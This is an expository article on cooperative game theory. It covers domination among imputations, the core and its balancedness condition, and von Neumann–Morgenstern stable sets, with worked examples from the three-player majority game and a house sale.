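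Sport provides analogies for cycles of domination. In a chess tournament, A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, and the "paper form" of teams or racehorses can be circular in the same way. Some mathematicians had used probability to analyse such comparisons. Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that this gave a complete understanding even of sport, and thought it quite inadequate for social organisation. A surprising chess result can be put down to luck, but luck cannot explain the cycle in the majority game, where every payoff is certain and every player's preference is fixed.

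The comparison with a tournament is close in the majority game. One imputation dominates another exactly when two of the three players get more in it, so if no player gets the same in both, exactly one of the two dominates the other. One could rank imputations by how much of the triangle of imputations each dominates. The equal division would come top, with two thirds of the triangle, while (1/2, 1/2, 0) dominates only half. But (1/2, 1/2, 0) dominates the equal division, so the ranking contradicts some of the dominations it is based on, much as a tournament's winner may have lost to a lower-ranked player.

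In section 4.5, von Neumann and Morgenstern gave intransitivity as the deeper reason for replacing the single best imputation with a set. In their view, a domination rules out one imputation without settling which one society will accept, so they did not predict that a society would go round a cycle. They called their theory "thoroughly static" and used the idea of movement only to test whether a state has a tendency to change. Laplace Mermoud treats domination as a process in which the current state moves towards the vectors that dominate it. The cycle is a more serious problem on that reading, because the players could follow it. Some later work uses a narrower relation, outvoting, which keeps only part of domination and is transitive.

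### Domination as a directed graph

Von Neumann and Morgenstern regretted that nobody had developed a general mathematics of comparisons without transitivity. *On Weakly Ordered Systems* (Richardson, 1946), an early contribution, represented such a relation as a directed graph, with a point for each element and an arrow from x to y when x dominates y. For a cooperative game, the points are the imputations. There are infinitely many whenever the players can gain by cooperating, so a drawing can show only some of them.

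In the graph, no arrow leads from a point to itself, because nothing dominates itself. The cycle in the majority game is a triangle of arrows that all run the same way round, and the five-player example is a pair of points with an arrow in each direction between them. An undominated imputation is a point with no incoming arrows.

One can label each arrow with the coalitions through which the domination holds. The arrows with any one label form a transitive graph without cycles. The full graph combines these graphs, so every cycle must contain arrows with different labels. The graph does not show the size of the gains. In the last step of the majority cycle, player 1 gains 0.05 and player 2 gains 0.5, but the arrow would be the same if both gained 0.5.

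Richardson's first version allowed at most one arrow between two points, which excludes mutual domination and therefore some games with five or more players. His *Relativization and Extension of Solutions of Irreflexive Relations* (1955) dropped this restriction and required only that nothing dominate itself. *Von Neumann–Morgenstern Hypergraphs* (2025) also starts from irreflexive directed graphs.

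The graph lets us study stable sets without mentioning payoffs or coalitions, but the theorems may need conditions that games do not meet. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had proved an existence theorem for relations without cycles, and Richardson looked for one that would allow some cycles. His 1946 theorem covers graphs in which every closed loop has an even number of arrows, whichever way the arrows point. This excludes the three-step cycle of the majority game and any three vectors x, y and z for which x dominates both y and z, and y dominates z, because those three arrows also form a loop of odd length. Domination via a single coalition produces such triples all the time, as in the chain that starts at (0, 0, 20). Richardson conceded that this condition, like transitivity, is too restrictive for games.

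## The core: payoff vectors that nothing dominates

Domination does not rank imputations, but it may leave some of them undominated. Textbooks define the core in two ways, and Kaneko and Wooders give both. One definition takes these undominated imputations. The other takes the imputations x that satisfy

x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

The inequalities involve neither domination nor any vector other than x. Because their solutions can differ from the undominated imputations, Grabisch (2021), in the lecture notes *Cooperative Game Theory*, calls the first set the core and the second the "domination core".

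In the game where any pair is worth 10 and all three players together are worth 20, a pair gets at least 10 exactly when the third player gets no more than 10. The core therefore consists of the imputations that give no player more than half the total. On the triangle of imputations, it is the smaller triangle that joins the midpoints of the sides, with a quarter of the area. The equal division, at the centre, is in the core even though it dominates no other imputation.

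### When the two definitions agree

In any game, no payoff vector dominates a member of the core. If x dominates y via S, then y(S) < x(S) ≤ v(S), so y violates the core inequality y(S) ≥ v(S).

The converse is less certain. Suppose y gives S less than v(S). The members have a reason to object, but they need an imputation x that expresses their objection, and x has to leave every outsider j with at least v({j}). So there are two ceilings on what x can give S. Affordability sets one at v(S), and the outsiders' minimum payoffs set the other at v(N) − Σ v({j}), where the sum runs over the players j outside S. Some imputation dominates y via S exactly when

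y(S) < v(S) and y(S) < v(N) − Σ v({j}).

Both inequalities are necessary because x(S) is larger than y(S) and cannot exceed either ceiling. They are also sufficient because the construction from the flow game still works if the members of S divide only the gap between y(S) and the lower ceiling. That leaves enough to give each outsider what they can get alone.

In a superadditive game, a coalition S can receive its full worth v(S) while leaving enough of v(N) to give each player outside S at least what that player could get alone. So if an imputation y gives the members of S less than v(S) in total, some other imputation dominates y via S. The undominated imputations are therefore exactly the core.

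The proof uses only part of superadditivity, namely

v(S) + Σ v({j}) ≤ v(N) for every coalition S.

If payoffs are measured so that each player alone is worth 0, this condition only requires that no coalition be worth more than the grand coalition. Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, call it very weak and expect it to hold in "all games likely to be met in practice". They credit E. Kohlberg with the observation that leads to it.

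Every game with a nonempty core meets the condition. If x is in the core, then v(N) is the sum of x(S) and the outsiders' payoffs. Since x(S) is at least v(S) and each outsider receives at least what that player can get alone, v(N) is at least v(S) plus the amounts the outsiders can get alone. Grabisch concludes that the two sets coincide whenever the inequalities have at least one solution. They can differ only when the core is empty but some imputations are undominated.

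### Undominated imputations without a core

This happens in a three-player game with v({1,2}) = 2, v(N) = 1 and a worth of 0 for every other coalition. A core vector would have to give players 1 and 2 together at least 2 out of a total of 1, which would leave player 3 with −1 or less. Player 3 can get 0 alone, so the inequalities have no solution.

The imputations are the divisions of one dollar, and only the pair {1,2} can object to any of them. Although v({1,2}) = 2, an imputation can give the pair at most v(N) − v({3}) = 1. An imputation y is therefore dominated exactly when y₁ + y₂ < 1, that is, when player 3 gets something. Every imputation that gives player 3 nothing is undominated.

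One of these is (1/2, 1/2, 0). Players 1 and 2 could get 1 each on their own, so it is hard to see why they would accept it. It is undominated only because every imputation distributes exactly 1, so none can give two players a total of 2. The inequalities exclude it, which is more sensible.

The discrepancy disappears if the comparison includes all preimputations. The vector (1, 1, −1) then dominates (1/2, 1/2, 0) via {1,2}, since the pair can obtain 2. Shapley and Shubik note that dropping the minimum payoff for single players makes the extra condition unnecessary. An objecting coalition can then always take its full worth and leave the outsiders with whatever remains, even a negative amount. In *The Farsighted Stable Set*, Ray and Vohra (2013) instead avoid the difficulty by defining an objection as a coalition and payoffs for its members only.

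The example is strange because players 1 and 2 produce a value of 2 by themselves but only 1 when player 3 joins them, as though player 3 could not stand aside. If merging destroys value, the players would do better to split up, and there is little reason to study divisions of v(N).

In superadditive games with transferable payoff, the core is also the same for each of four sets of outcomes that Aumann considers comparing. The sets differ in whether each player must get at least what they can get alone and whether the players may waste part of what they could have. Without transferable payoff, he proves the same result if the set of payoffs that all the players can reach together is a polyhedron, as it is in every game with finitely many strategies. He gives a counterexample in which that set has a curved boundary.

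### Why the majority game has no core

In the majority game, the inequalities for the three pairs are

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.

Each player appears in two of the three pairs, so adding the pairs' inequalities gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3. Satisfying every pair would therefore take at least 3/2, but the players have only 1, so the core is empty. Because the game is superadditive, every imputation in the triangle has another that dominates it. In any imputation, at least one player gets a positive amount, so the other two together get less than 1 and can both raise their payoffs by splitting the whole dollar between themselves.

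Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley, working independently in the 1960s, extended this kind of calculation to every game. Take a collection of coalitions and give each coalition S in it a positive weight λ_S. The collection is balanced if, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. Grabisch explains the weights as shares of time. Each player has one unit of time and spends all of it, a fraction λ_S in each coalition S to which the player belongs, while S produces the same fraction of its worth. The game is balanced if no such timetable produces more than the grand coalition does by working full time:

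Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N) for every balanced collection.

The Bondareva–Shapley theorem says that a game has a non-empty core exactly when it is balanced. In the majority game, each player can spend half the time in each of two pairs. The three pairs have weights of 1/2 and produce

1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1 = 3/2,

which is more than v(N) = 1.

One half of the theorem follows from the definition. If x is in the core, then Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ Σ λ_S x(S). The weights on each player's payoff in the right-hand sum add up to 1, so that sum equals x(N) = v(N).

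For the other half, Grabisch uses linear programming. The first problem is to find the smallest total payoff that gives every coalition at least its worth. This total cannot be less than v(N), because N is itself a coalition, and the core is non-empty exactly when it equals v(N). The dual problem is to choose balanced weights that make Σ λ_S v(S) as large as possible. By the duality theorem, the two problems have the same optimal value, so if no balanced collection produces more than v(N), the core is non-empty. For the majority game the common value is 3/2, attained by the payoffs (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) in the first problem and by the weights of 1/2 in the dual.

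In a superadditive game with three players, the three pairs are the only collection that needs checking. There is a core exactly when

v({1,2}) + v({1,3}) + v({2,3}) ≤ 2v(N).

The vote between policies A and B fails this test, since 20 + 15 + 15 = 50 and 2v(N) = 40. Kaneko and Wooders compare it with a vote in which policy A still gives (10, 10, 0) but policy B gives nobody anything. The pairs are now worth 20, 10 and 10, which add up to 40. The core has one member, (10, 10, 0), which the players reach by passing policy A without any payments. Kaneko and Wooders report that, in general, a majority vote with side payments has a nonempty core only if a single alternative gives every majority its highest total, and the core then consists of that alternative's payoffs with no side payments.

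Larger games have more collections to check. With four players, the coalitions {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,3,4} form a balanced collection with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. It is enough to check the minimal collections, those that contain no smaller balanced collection. Grabisch proves that each of these has exactly one set of weights and contains at most n coalitions.

Adding a player can also restore a core. Shapley and Shubik describe a four-player game in which players 1, 2 and 3 play the majority game among themselves. Player 4 adds nothing when joining one or two of them, and every trio is worth 1, but all four together are worth 2. The equal division (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is in the core, since it gives each pair 1 and each trio 3/2. Without player 4, players 1, 2 and 3 would have only 1 to share instead of 3/2, which is too little to give each of their pairs 1.

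### What the core leaves out

Knowing the core of a superadditive game is enough to determine which imputations are dominated, but not which vectors dominate them, which coalitions object, or whether those objections withstand further objections.

The vote in which policy B gives nobody anything shows how much this can matter. Neither (6, 6, 8) nor (14, 6, 0) is in the core, whose only member is (10, 10, 0). That vector dominates (6, 6, 8) via {1,2}, and nothing dominates it, so no further objection is possible. In (14, 6, 0), players 2 and 3 together get 6 but can secure 10, and Kaneko and Wooders give (10, 8, 2) as a vector that dominates it via {2,3}. But players 1 and 2 would then have 18 together and can secure 20, so they can object with (11, 9, 0), where players 2 and 3 again get less than they can secure. The core member does not dominate (14, 6, 0), because player 1 would lose by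 the change and player 3 would gain nothing. Every vector that dominates (14, 6, 0) is therefore itself dominated, yet the core excludes (14, 6, 0) just as it excludes (6, 6, 8).

Two games can have the same core but different domination relations. If each pair in the majority game were worth 0.8 instead of 1, the core would still be empty. Giving every pair at least 0.8 would take a total of at least 1.2 (half of 2.4, since each player is in two pairs), and the three players have only 1 to divide. But (1/2, 1/2, 0) would no longer dominate the equal division, because it gives players 1 and 2 a total of 1, and they could get only 0.8 on their own.

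A change in the characteristic function can also leave every domination unchanged. Shapley and Shubik point out that in their four-player game, the worth of {1,2,3} could rise from 1 to 3/2 without affecting domination. If the three players' payoffs in a dominating imputation x total at most 3/2, then some two of them together get at most 1, which that pair can obtain on its own. Any domination via the trio is therefore already a domination via a pair. Shapley and Shubik call two games d-equivalent when they have the same imputations and the same dominations among those imputations. Such games have the same stable sets, and the same core if both cores are nonempty.

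The core excludes every dominated imputation, regardless of which imputation dominates it. Every stable set contains the core, but it may also contain dominated imputations, as long as the imputations that dominate them lie outside the set.

### The history of the core

In a footnote to section 4.6.2 of their book, Von Neumann and Morgenstern consider the stricter requirement that nothing at all dominate a member of a solution. They reject it because it is in general impossible to meet.

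Their interest in zero-sum games made the objection particularly strong. In such a game, the worths of a coalition S and its opponents add up to v(N). A core vector would have to give S at least v(S) and everyone else at least v(N) − v(S). These minimums add up to v(N), so every coalition, including each single player, would get exactly its worth. No coalition could then be worth more than the sum of what its members can get alone. The core of a zero-sum game is therefore empty if any group gains by cooperating. A theory that accepted only undominated imputations would have offered no solution to the games that fill much of the 1944 book.

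The idea dates back to 1881, when the economist Francis Edgeworth studied the trades that no group of traders would want to renegotiate and represented them by his contract curve. Game theorists identified the corresponding set in the early 1950s, but they disagree about who deserves the credit. Aumann (1961) says that von Neumann and Morgenstern had already used the core and that Donald Gillies was the first to define it explicitly. Gillies did so in work that began with his 1953 Princeton thesis. *A short and nice survey of Loyd Shapley contributions by Larry Blume* traces the modern core both to that thesis and to notes that Shapley wrote in 1952 on variants of von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution. *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley* (Zhao, 2018) says that Shapley was first, but dates his definition to 1955. That is two years after Gillies's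 thesis, so the dispute is presumably also about what counts as defining the core as a solution.

### Why the core became the more widely used concept

The American Economic Association, in *Lloyd Shapley, Distinguished Fellow 2007*, calls the core probably the most commonly used cooperative solution concept in economics. Part of the reason is convenience. Ray and Vohra point out that one can test each imputation for membership in the core by itself, whereas the definition of a stable set is circular, because whether an imputation belongs depends on what else is in the set. The test for the core is a finite list of linear inequalities, so the core is a convex set with flat sides, and linear programming can determine whether it is empty. Grabisch notes that nobody knows a comparable condition for the existence of stable sets.

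The other part of the reason is that the core fits markets. Suppose a seller values a house at $150,000, and two buyers would pay up to $175,000 and $200,000. In thousands of dollars, the seller alone is worth 150, the seller with the first buyer 175, and the seller with the second buyer 200, as are all three together. The buyers are worth nothing without the seller. The seller and the second buyer must get at least 200 between them, which leaves nothing for the first buyer. The seller and the first buyer must also get at least 175 between them, so the seller must get at least 175. In the core, therefore, the second buyer gets the house for a price between $175,000, the most the first buyer would pay, and $200,000.

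Shapley and Shubik prove that a market has a nonempty core if its traders exchange divisible goods and money and have continuous, concave utility functions. The proof starts from competitive prices, at which each trader buys the best affordable bundle and the purchases are compatible.

- Suppose the members of a coalition S trade only with one another and reach their highest total, v(S).
- Each member could have bought the same goods at the market prices, so the member's payoff in the market is at least the utility of those goods minus the net cost of buying them.
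- Added up over S, the net costs cancel, because the members only pass their own goods around. Their payoffs in the market therefore add up to at least v(S).

No coalition can improve on the competitive outcome, so it belongs to the core. In 1959 Martin Shubik identified the core of a simple market with Edgeworth's contract curve and showed that, under certain conditions, the core shrinks towards a single imputation as the number of traders grows. Economists could therefore use the core to explain competitive prices by what groups of traders can obtain, without assuming that anyone takes prices as given.

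Shapley and Shubik also show that the games that can arise from markets of this kind are exactly the totally balanced games, in which every group of players, taken as a game of its own, has a non-empty core. The majority game is not totally balanced. Neither is the four-player game built on it, because the game restricted to players 1, 2 and 3 has an empty core. Raising the worth of that trio to 3/2 produces a market game and leaves every domination unchanged.

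The worths of the coalitions determine the core of a market game, but not which of its members are competitive outcomes. Shapley and Shubik (1975), in *Competitive Outcomes in the Cores of Market Games*, show that for any member of the core, some market produces the same game and has that member as its only competitive outcome. They also show that the same game comes from a market in which every member of the core is a competitive outcome.

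## Stable sets: how domination defines them

The core excludes an imputation if anything at all dominates it, and in the majority game this leaves nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern chose to count only the objections that come from inside a chosen set. In section 4.5.3 of their book, a set V of imputations is stable when it meets two conditions:

- Internal stability: no member of V dominates another member.
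- External stability: for every imputation outside V, some member of V dominates it.

The two conditions combine into one. V is stable when its members are exactly the imputations that no member of V dominates. Internal stability ensures that V contains only such imputations, and external stability ensures that it contains all of them.

In the majority game, the whole triangle of imputations fails the first condition because (1/2, 1/2, 0) dominates the equal division. The set containing only the equal division meets the first condition because it has just one member, but it fails the second because the equal division does not dominate (1/2, 1/2, 0). A stable set has to be small enough that no member dominates another and large enough that every imputation outside it is dominated by some member.

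### A circular definition that still excludes things

Whether an imputation belongs to V depends on what else belongs to V. Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected this to trouble readers and answered in section 4.5.4 that the two conditions determine unambiguously whether any given set is stable. The conditions do not determine in advance how many stable sets a game has, which could be none, one or several. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore conceded that they had defined a property of sets and had not singled out one set.

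An equation such as x = x² is circular in the same way, since x appears on both sides, but one can still test whether any given number satisfies it. Only 0 and 1 do. No number satisfies x = x + 1.

### Why a single imputation is not enough

If V has only one member x, internal stability is automatic and external stability requires x to dominate every other imputation. This is the "best" imputation that von Neumann and Morgenstern had first looked for, and it cannot exist in any game with more than one imputation. In such a game, v(N) exceeds what the players can get separately, so x gives some player i more than v({i}). If a little is taken from i and divided among the others, only i prefers x to the resulting imputation, and one imputation cannot dominate another via a single player. *Games and Decisions* (Luce and Raiffa, 1957) also reports that a stable set with one member occurs only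 in games where cooperation gains nothing.

If domination had no cycles, the undominated imputations would be a natural replacement for the single best one. *Characterizing Von Neumann-Morgenstern Stable Sets in Infinite Sets* gives conditions under which the undominated elements of an infinite set form a stable set. The proof requires a compact set, a closedness condition on the relation, and a consistency condition that rules out cycles. The majority game violates the consistency condition and has no undominated imputations. In such a game, the members of a stable set must be chosen together, because each belongs to the set on the basis that no other member dominates it.

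A cycle can also prevent this. Suppose the dollar could be divided only in the three ways from the earlier cycle, (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0.45, 0, 0.55). In any pair, one division dominates the other, so V could contain only one of the three, and that one would dominate only one of the other two, leaving the third undominated. *Matching with Incomplete Preferences* (2022) uses this argument to show how easily a matching problem can lack a stable set. The full majority game avoids this problem because it has other imputations. For example, (1/2, 0, 1/2) dominates (0, 0.6, 0.4) via {1,3}, and neither (1/2, 0, 1/2) nor (0.5, 0.5, 0) dominates the other.

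### Three even splits

The vectors (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2), together with (0, 1/2, 1/2), make up the best-known stable set of the majority game. In each of the three, two players form a pair and divide the dollar equally.

The set is internally stable because no member dominates another. In a move from one member to another, one player stays at 1/2, one goes from 1/2 to 0, and one goes from 0 to 1/2. Only the last player gains, and a single player is not enough for one imputation to dominate another.

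For external stability, take any imputation y outside the set. At most one player gets 1/2 or more in y, because if two players did, they would have exactly 1/2 each, the third would have nothing, and y would be in the set. So at least two players get less than 1/2 each. The member of the set that gives two such players 1/2 each dominates y via that pair, which can secure the required total of 1.

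For example, (0.7, 0.3, 0) gives players 2 and 3 less than 1/2 each, so (0, 1/2, 1/2) dominates it. On the triangle of imputations, the three members are the midpoints of the sides, and each dominates half of the area. All three dominate the imputations inside the triangle formed by joining the midpoints, where every player gets less than 1/2. Near a corner, where one player gets more than 1/2, only one member dominates.

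### Sets that fix one player's payoff

The majority game has infinitely many other stable sets. Fix a number c with 0 ≤ c < 1/2, give player 3 exactly c, and let players 1 and 2 divide the rest in every possible way. The set V_c contains the vectors

(a, 1 − c − a, c) with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 − c.

Internal stability holds because player 3 gets the same amount in every member of the set and players 1 and 2 have opposite interests, so only one player can gain in moving from one member to another.

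For external stability, take an imputation y outside V_c, so that y₃ is either more than c or less than c.

- If y₃ > c, players 1 and 2 together get less than 1 − c. Adding half of y₃ − c to each of their payoffs gives a member of V_c that dominates y via {1,2}.
- If y₃ < c and y₁ < 1 − c, the member (1 − c, 0, c) dominates y via {1,3}.
- If y₃ < c and y₂ < 1 − c, the member (0, 1 − c, c) dominates y via {2,3}.

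The only remaining possibility is that y₁ and y₂ are both at least 1 − c. Their sum would then be at least 2 − 2c, which is more than 1 because c is less than 1/2. The payoffs in an imputation total at most 1, so this is impossible, and the three cases cover all possibilities.

The bound on c is exact. If c is 1/2 or more, no member of V_c gives player 1 or player 2 more than 1/2. Player 3 prefers every member to (1/2, 1/2, 0), but neither of the other players does, so no member dominates it. For games in which n players divide a dollar and a coalition needs all but one of them to control the dollar, a theorem in *n-Person Games* (1968) implies the corresponding bound, c < 1/(n − 1), which for three players is again c < 1/2.

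Such sets are called discriminatory because player 3 has to take a fixed amount, c, while players 1 and 2 bargain over the rest of the dollar. The name fits c = 0 better than c = 0.45, where player 3 gets more than the other two players' average of 0.275.

The fixed payoff can also be player 1's or player 2's. Every imputation in the triangle therefore belongs to at least one stable set, because at least one of its three payoffs must be below 1/2, and fixing that payoff gives a stable set that contains the imputation. The equal division, for example, belongs to V_c with c = 1/3.

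### What happens if the definition changes

The versions of domination compared earlier leave the same imputations undominated, but they do not produce the same stable sets.

Suppose first that a coalition could object only with a vector that gives it exactly its worth, rather than at most its worth. The three even splits would still form a stable set, because each objection in the proof gives a pair exactly 1. But V_c would not be stable for any c > 0. Take c = 0.2 and the outside imputation (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Under the actual definition, the member (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) dominates it via {1,2}. Under the equality version it does not, because players 1 and 2 get only 0.8 in total and their worth is 1. No other member dominates it either, because every member gives players 1 and 2 a total of 0.8, and player 3 would not join an objection that lowers their payoff from 0.4 to 0.2. The discriminatory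 sets with c > 0 are therefore stable only if players 1 and 2 can object with a vector that leaves player 3 some of what they could have taken themselves.

Allowing weak gains, where one member of a coalition gains and the other stays level, would have a larger effect. Then (1/2, 0, 1/2) would dominate (1/2, 1/2, 0) via {1,3}, because player 3 gains and player 1 is indifferent, so the set of three even splits would not be internally stable. Nor would any V_c, since player 3 receives the same amount in all its members and could join player 1 in moving to any member that gives player 1 more.

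If domination required only that no member of the coalition do worse and at least one do better, the three-player majority game would have no stable set. Given any two different imputations, at least two players would do no worse in one than in the other, and at least one of those players would do better. One imputation would therefore always dominate the other, so an internally stable set could have only one member, x. But x would not dominate an imputation that takes a little from one player and splits it between the other two, so the set would not be externally stable. The stable sets of this game rely on the strict condition, which lets a player who gets the same in two members block a move between them.

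The choice between imputations and preimputations matters too. Luce and Raiffa report a theorem by Shapley that a stable set of imputations remains stable among all preimputations exactly when, for each player i, some member gives i no more than v({i}). The set of three even splits meets this condition, since each player gets 0 in one of them. V_c does not if c > 0. The preimputation (1, 1, −1) then lies outside V_c, and no member dominates it, because players 1 and 2 would lose by moving to any member and player 3 cannot secure c alone. Gillies proved that including divisions that waste part of v(N) in the comparison does not change the stable sets, provided each player must still get at least what that player can get alone.

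### The core lies in every stable set

Every stable set contains the core. Suppose x is in the core but outside some stable set V. By external stability, a member of V dominates x, which is impossible because nothing dominates a member of the core. Karmokar and Mishra use the same argument for their model of firms and workers, where a dominating outcome would give some firm and its team a reason to break away.

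A stable set can be much larger than the core. In the earlier vote whose core contains only (10, 10, 0), players 1 and 2 can secure the full 20. The vectors (t, 20 − t, 0), with t between 0 and 20, form a stable set. No member dominates another, because player 3 always gets nothing and the other two have opposite interests. If an imputation gives player 3 a positive amount, players 1 and 2 can split that amount between themselves, which produces a member of the set that dominates the original imputation.

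This set contains (14, 6, 0), which is not in the core. The earlier objection to (14, 6, 0) was (10, 8, 2), which is outside the set because it gives player 3 a positive payoff. The allocation (11, 9, 0), which is in the set, dominates (10, 8, 2).

The core is always internally stable, because nothing dominates any of its members, but it may not be externally stable. *A characterization of the von Neumann and Morgenstern stable set* (2026) gives examples of matching markets where the core is externally stable and others where it is not. It also describes the only way to enlarge the core in matching markets so that it becomes externally stable and stays internally stable.

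### No stable set contains another

No stable set can strictly contain another. Suppose V and W are both stable, and W contains all of V and also some y outside V. Since V is stable, some member x of V dominates y. But x and y are both in W, which contradicts W's internal stability.

A stable set therefore stops being stable if it gains or loses a single member. In particular, every stable set is a maximal internally stable set, because every imputation outside it is dominated by some member.

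The converse is false, and the majority game provides a counterexample. The imputations (a, 1/2 − a, 1/2), which give player 3 exactly 1/2, form an internally stable set. Any other imputation differs from most of them in all three payoffs. Whenever two imputations in this game differ in all three payoffs, one dominates the other, so no imputation can be added without losing internal stability. Yet the set is not externally stable, because no member dominates (1/2, 1/2, 0).

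Starting with a few compatible imputations and adding more until no more fit therefore does not always produce a stable set. *Internal Closedness and von Neumann-Morgenstern Stability in Matching Theory* (2022) studies the sets this procedure does produce, which it calls internally closed. In the matching problems it considers, any internally stable collection can be extended to an internally closed one, but not always to a stable set. A planner who wants to keep certain matchings available may have to accept a set that is internally closed but not stable.

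### Stable sets as standards of behavior

Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpret a stable set as a "standard of behavior", or the established order of a society. In their view, people usually accept a range of divisions that express some common principle, rather than fixing one rigid division. In the majority game, the three even splits express the principle that two players combine and share equally, while the divisions in V_c express the principle that player 3 gets c and the others bargain over the rest.

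On this reading, internal stability means that the standard is consistent, because no accepted division dominates another. External stability means that people can use the standard to discredit any division that violates it. Neither condition prevents a division outside the standard from dominating an accepted one. But if an outside division x dominates an accepted division y, some accepted division z dominates x, and z cannot dominate y because both are accepted.

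Suppose the three even splits are the standard and players 1 and 2 have agreed on (1/2, 1/2, 0). Player 3 offers player 2 the division (0, 0.6, 0.4), which both prefer, and player 2 breaks the agreement to gain 0.1. This division is outside the standard, and (1/2, 0, 1/2) dominates it via {1,3}, which leaves player 2 with nothing.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued that once players accept a standard, a division outside it will not attract them even if they prefer it, because they regard it as "unsound". Nisan (2021), in *What is a VNM stable set, really?*, restates this in terms of beliefs. All players consider the same set of imputations plausible as final results. If a plausible imputation dominates x, x is not plausible, because the coalition concerned would act. If x is not plausible, some plausible imputation must dominate it, because a coalition would not move to a result that it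 does not expect to last. The sets that satisfy both requirements are exactly the stable sets. This interpretation assumes that the players agree on what is plausible before they start, and the theory does not explain how they came to agree.

The definition also does not require that anyone who breaks a standard end up worse off. Luce and Raiffa describe unpublished work by William Vickrey that adds this requirement. Vickrey calls a stable set strong if, whenever a coalition moves from a vector in the set to a dominating vector outside it, every return to the set via domination leaves at least one member of that coalition worse off than at the start.

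The three even splits are strong because a player who gives up 1/2 for a larger share ends up with nothing. If a pair objects to (1/2, 1/2, 0), both must gain, so the pair must be player 3 and one of the others, say player 2, who then gets more than 1/2. No split in the stable set gives anyone more than 1/2, so player 2 cannot gain from an objection that returns to the set. Players 1 and 3 make that objection, and the only split in the set that gives both of them something is (1/2, 0, 1/2), which leaves player 2 with nothing.

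The discriminatory sets are not strong. Let c = 0.25 and start from (0.65, 0.10, 0.25). Players 2 and 3 can move to (0, 0.6, 0.4), and players 1 and 2 can then return to the standard with (0.1, 0.65, 0.25). Player 3 is back at 0.25, and player 2 has gone from 0.10 to 0.65. Player 2 therefore has good reason to break this standard, so something other than the fear of losing would have to keep players to it. Vickrey found that his requirement removed many stable sets in games with a fixed total but only a few in three-player games with a variable total.

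### How well the interpretation fits a market

The earlier house sale, in which the seller values the house at 150 and the two buyers value it at 175 and 200 (in thousands of dollars), shows what a standard can mean economically. In the core, the price p is at least 175 and the first buyer gets nothing. Luce and Raiffa suggest that the members of a stable set outside the core represent collusion between the buyers, who agree to keep the price below 175 and share the savings.

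Suppose the agreement gives the first buyer one third of the saving, 175 − p. At a price of 160, the seller gets 160, the first buyer 5 and the second buyer 35. The core and all such divisions with p between 150 and 175 together form a stable set:

- A higher price helps the seller and never helps either buyer. The seller would therefore oppose any move that a buyer wants, and the buyers are worth nothing without the seller, so no member dominates another.
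- Any imputation outside the set pays one of the buyers less than the member with the same payoff for the seller does. The seller and this buyer can both gain by moving to a member with a slightly higher price, and they can afford to do so.

Luce and Raiffa's formula gives the first buyer a third of 200 − p, which works only if both buyers value the house equally. With the numbers here, the resulting set would include (175, 8⅓, 16⅔), which the core member (180, 0, 20) dominates.

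A different rule for sharing the saving gives a different stable set, as long as a higher price never benefits either buyer. Luce and Raiffa compare the rule to a "going" price for the first buyer's cooperation. The characteristic function does not determine that price, but custom plausibly would. The interpretation is more convincing here than in the majority game, where it is hard to say what custom would fix player 3's share at 0.2 rather than 0.3.

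### The complaint that there are too many standards

Since every imputation in the majority game belongs to some stable set, the theory rules out no division of the dollar until someone specifies the standard. The logician J. C. C. McKinsey, whom Luce and Raiffa quote, called this "an embarrassing richness of solutions". He also reported a doubt about whether knowing a stable set would help anyone play more profitably.

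Forgó (2004) explains in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory* that von Neumann and Morgenstern left open which member of a stable set the players will reach once a standard is chosen. The result may depend on the players' bargaining ability, outside forces or chance.

Some of the divisions that a standard permits are also hard to defend. *Matching with Incomplete Preferences* objects that a stable set can include an outcome that dominates nothing while excluding everything that dominates it. For example, V_c with c = 0 contains (1, 0, 0), which dominates no other division and is dominated by every imputation that pays both player 2 and player 3 something. It belongs to the set only because all of those imputations are excluded. Players 2 and 3 could take the whole dollar from player 1, but the standard, under which player 3 never gets anything, stops them.

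Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not consider it a defect that a game can have many stable sets. They argued that the same physical facts can support different social orders, each stable once people generally accept it and each in conflict with the others. A theory that always picked out one division would have to rule this out or rely on a principle about how people ought to share, and they wanted to study "where the equilibrium of forces lies" without such a principle. They added that social scientists disagreed about whether the same circumstances can support several stable orders, and that small games could provide exact examples.

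The examples show that several orders can each be consistent with the same facts. They are not evidence that actual societies differ for this reason, since von Neumann and Morgenstern compared no societies. The theory permits many standards, but it also excludes some. In the majority game, it excludes any standard that guarantees one player half the dollar or more, and any standard that accepts only the equal division.

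Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted that a game might have many stable sets, but wrote that a game with none would require a fundamental change in the theory.

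## Games in which core members dominate everything outside the core

Every stable set contains the core, and no stable set contains another, so if the core is externally stable, it is the game's only stable set. Laplace Mermoud assumes that all the players will cooperate if they start in the core or at a point that a core member dominates. On that assumption, they cooperate from every starting point exactly when the core is stable.

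The three-player game in which any pair is worth 10 and all three players together are worth 20 has a stable core. The core consists of the imputations that give nobody more than 10. If an imputation gives player 1 more than 10, players 2 and 3 together get less than the 10 they can secure. They can split the shortfall, so that both gain and player 1 is left with 10. Since players 2 and 3 now share 10 in total, neither gets more than 10, and the new imputation is in the core.

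### A core whose members cannot answer every objection

A non-empty core need not be stable. In Laplace Mermoud's second flow game, {a,b} and {a,c} are worth 8 each, {b,c} is worth 4 and all three players together are worth 12. In every core allocation, {a,b} gets at least 8 of the 12 units, so c gets at most 4. Likewise, b gets at most 4, so a gets at least 4.

This is why no core member dominates (2, 5, 5). Only {a,b} and {a,c} have a shortfall there, and an objection by either pair would have to give b or c more than 5.

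Gillies proved in 1959 that if the core is stable, then for each player some core member pays that player exactly what the player could get alone. Player a can get nothing alone but gets at least 4 in every core member, so this core is not stable.

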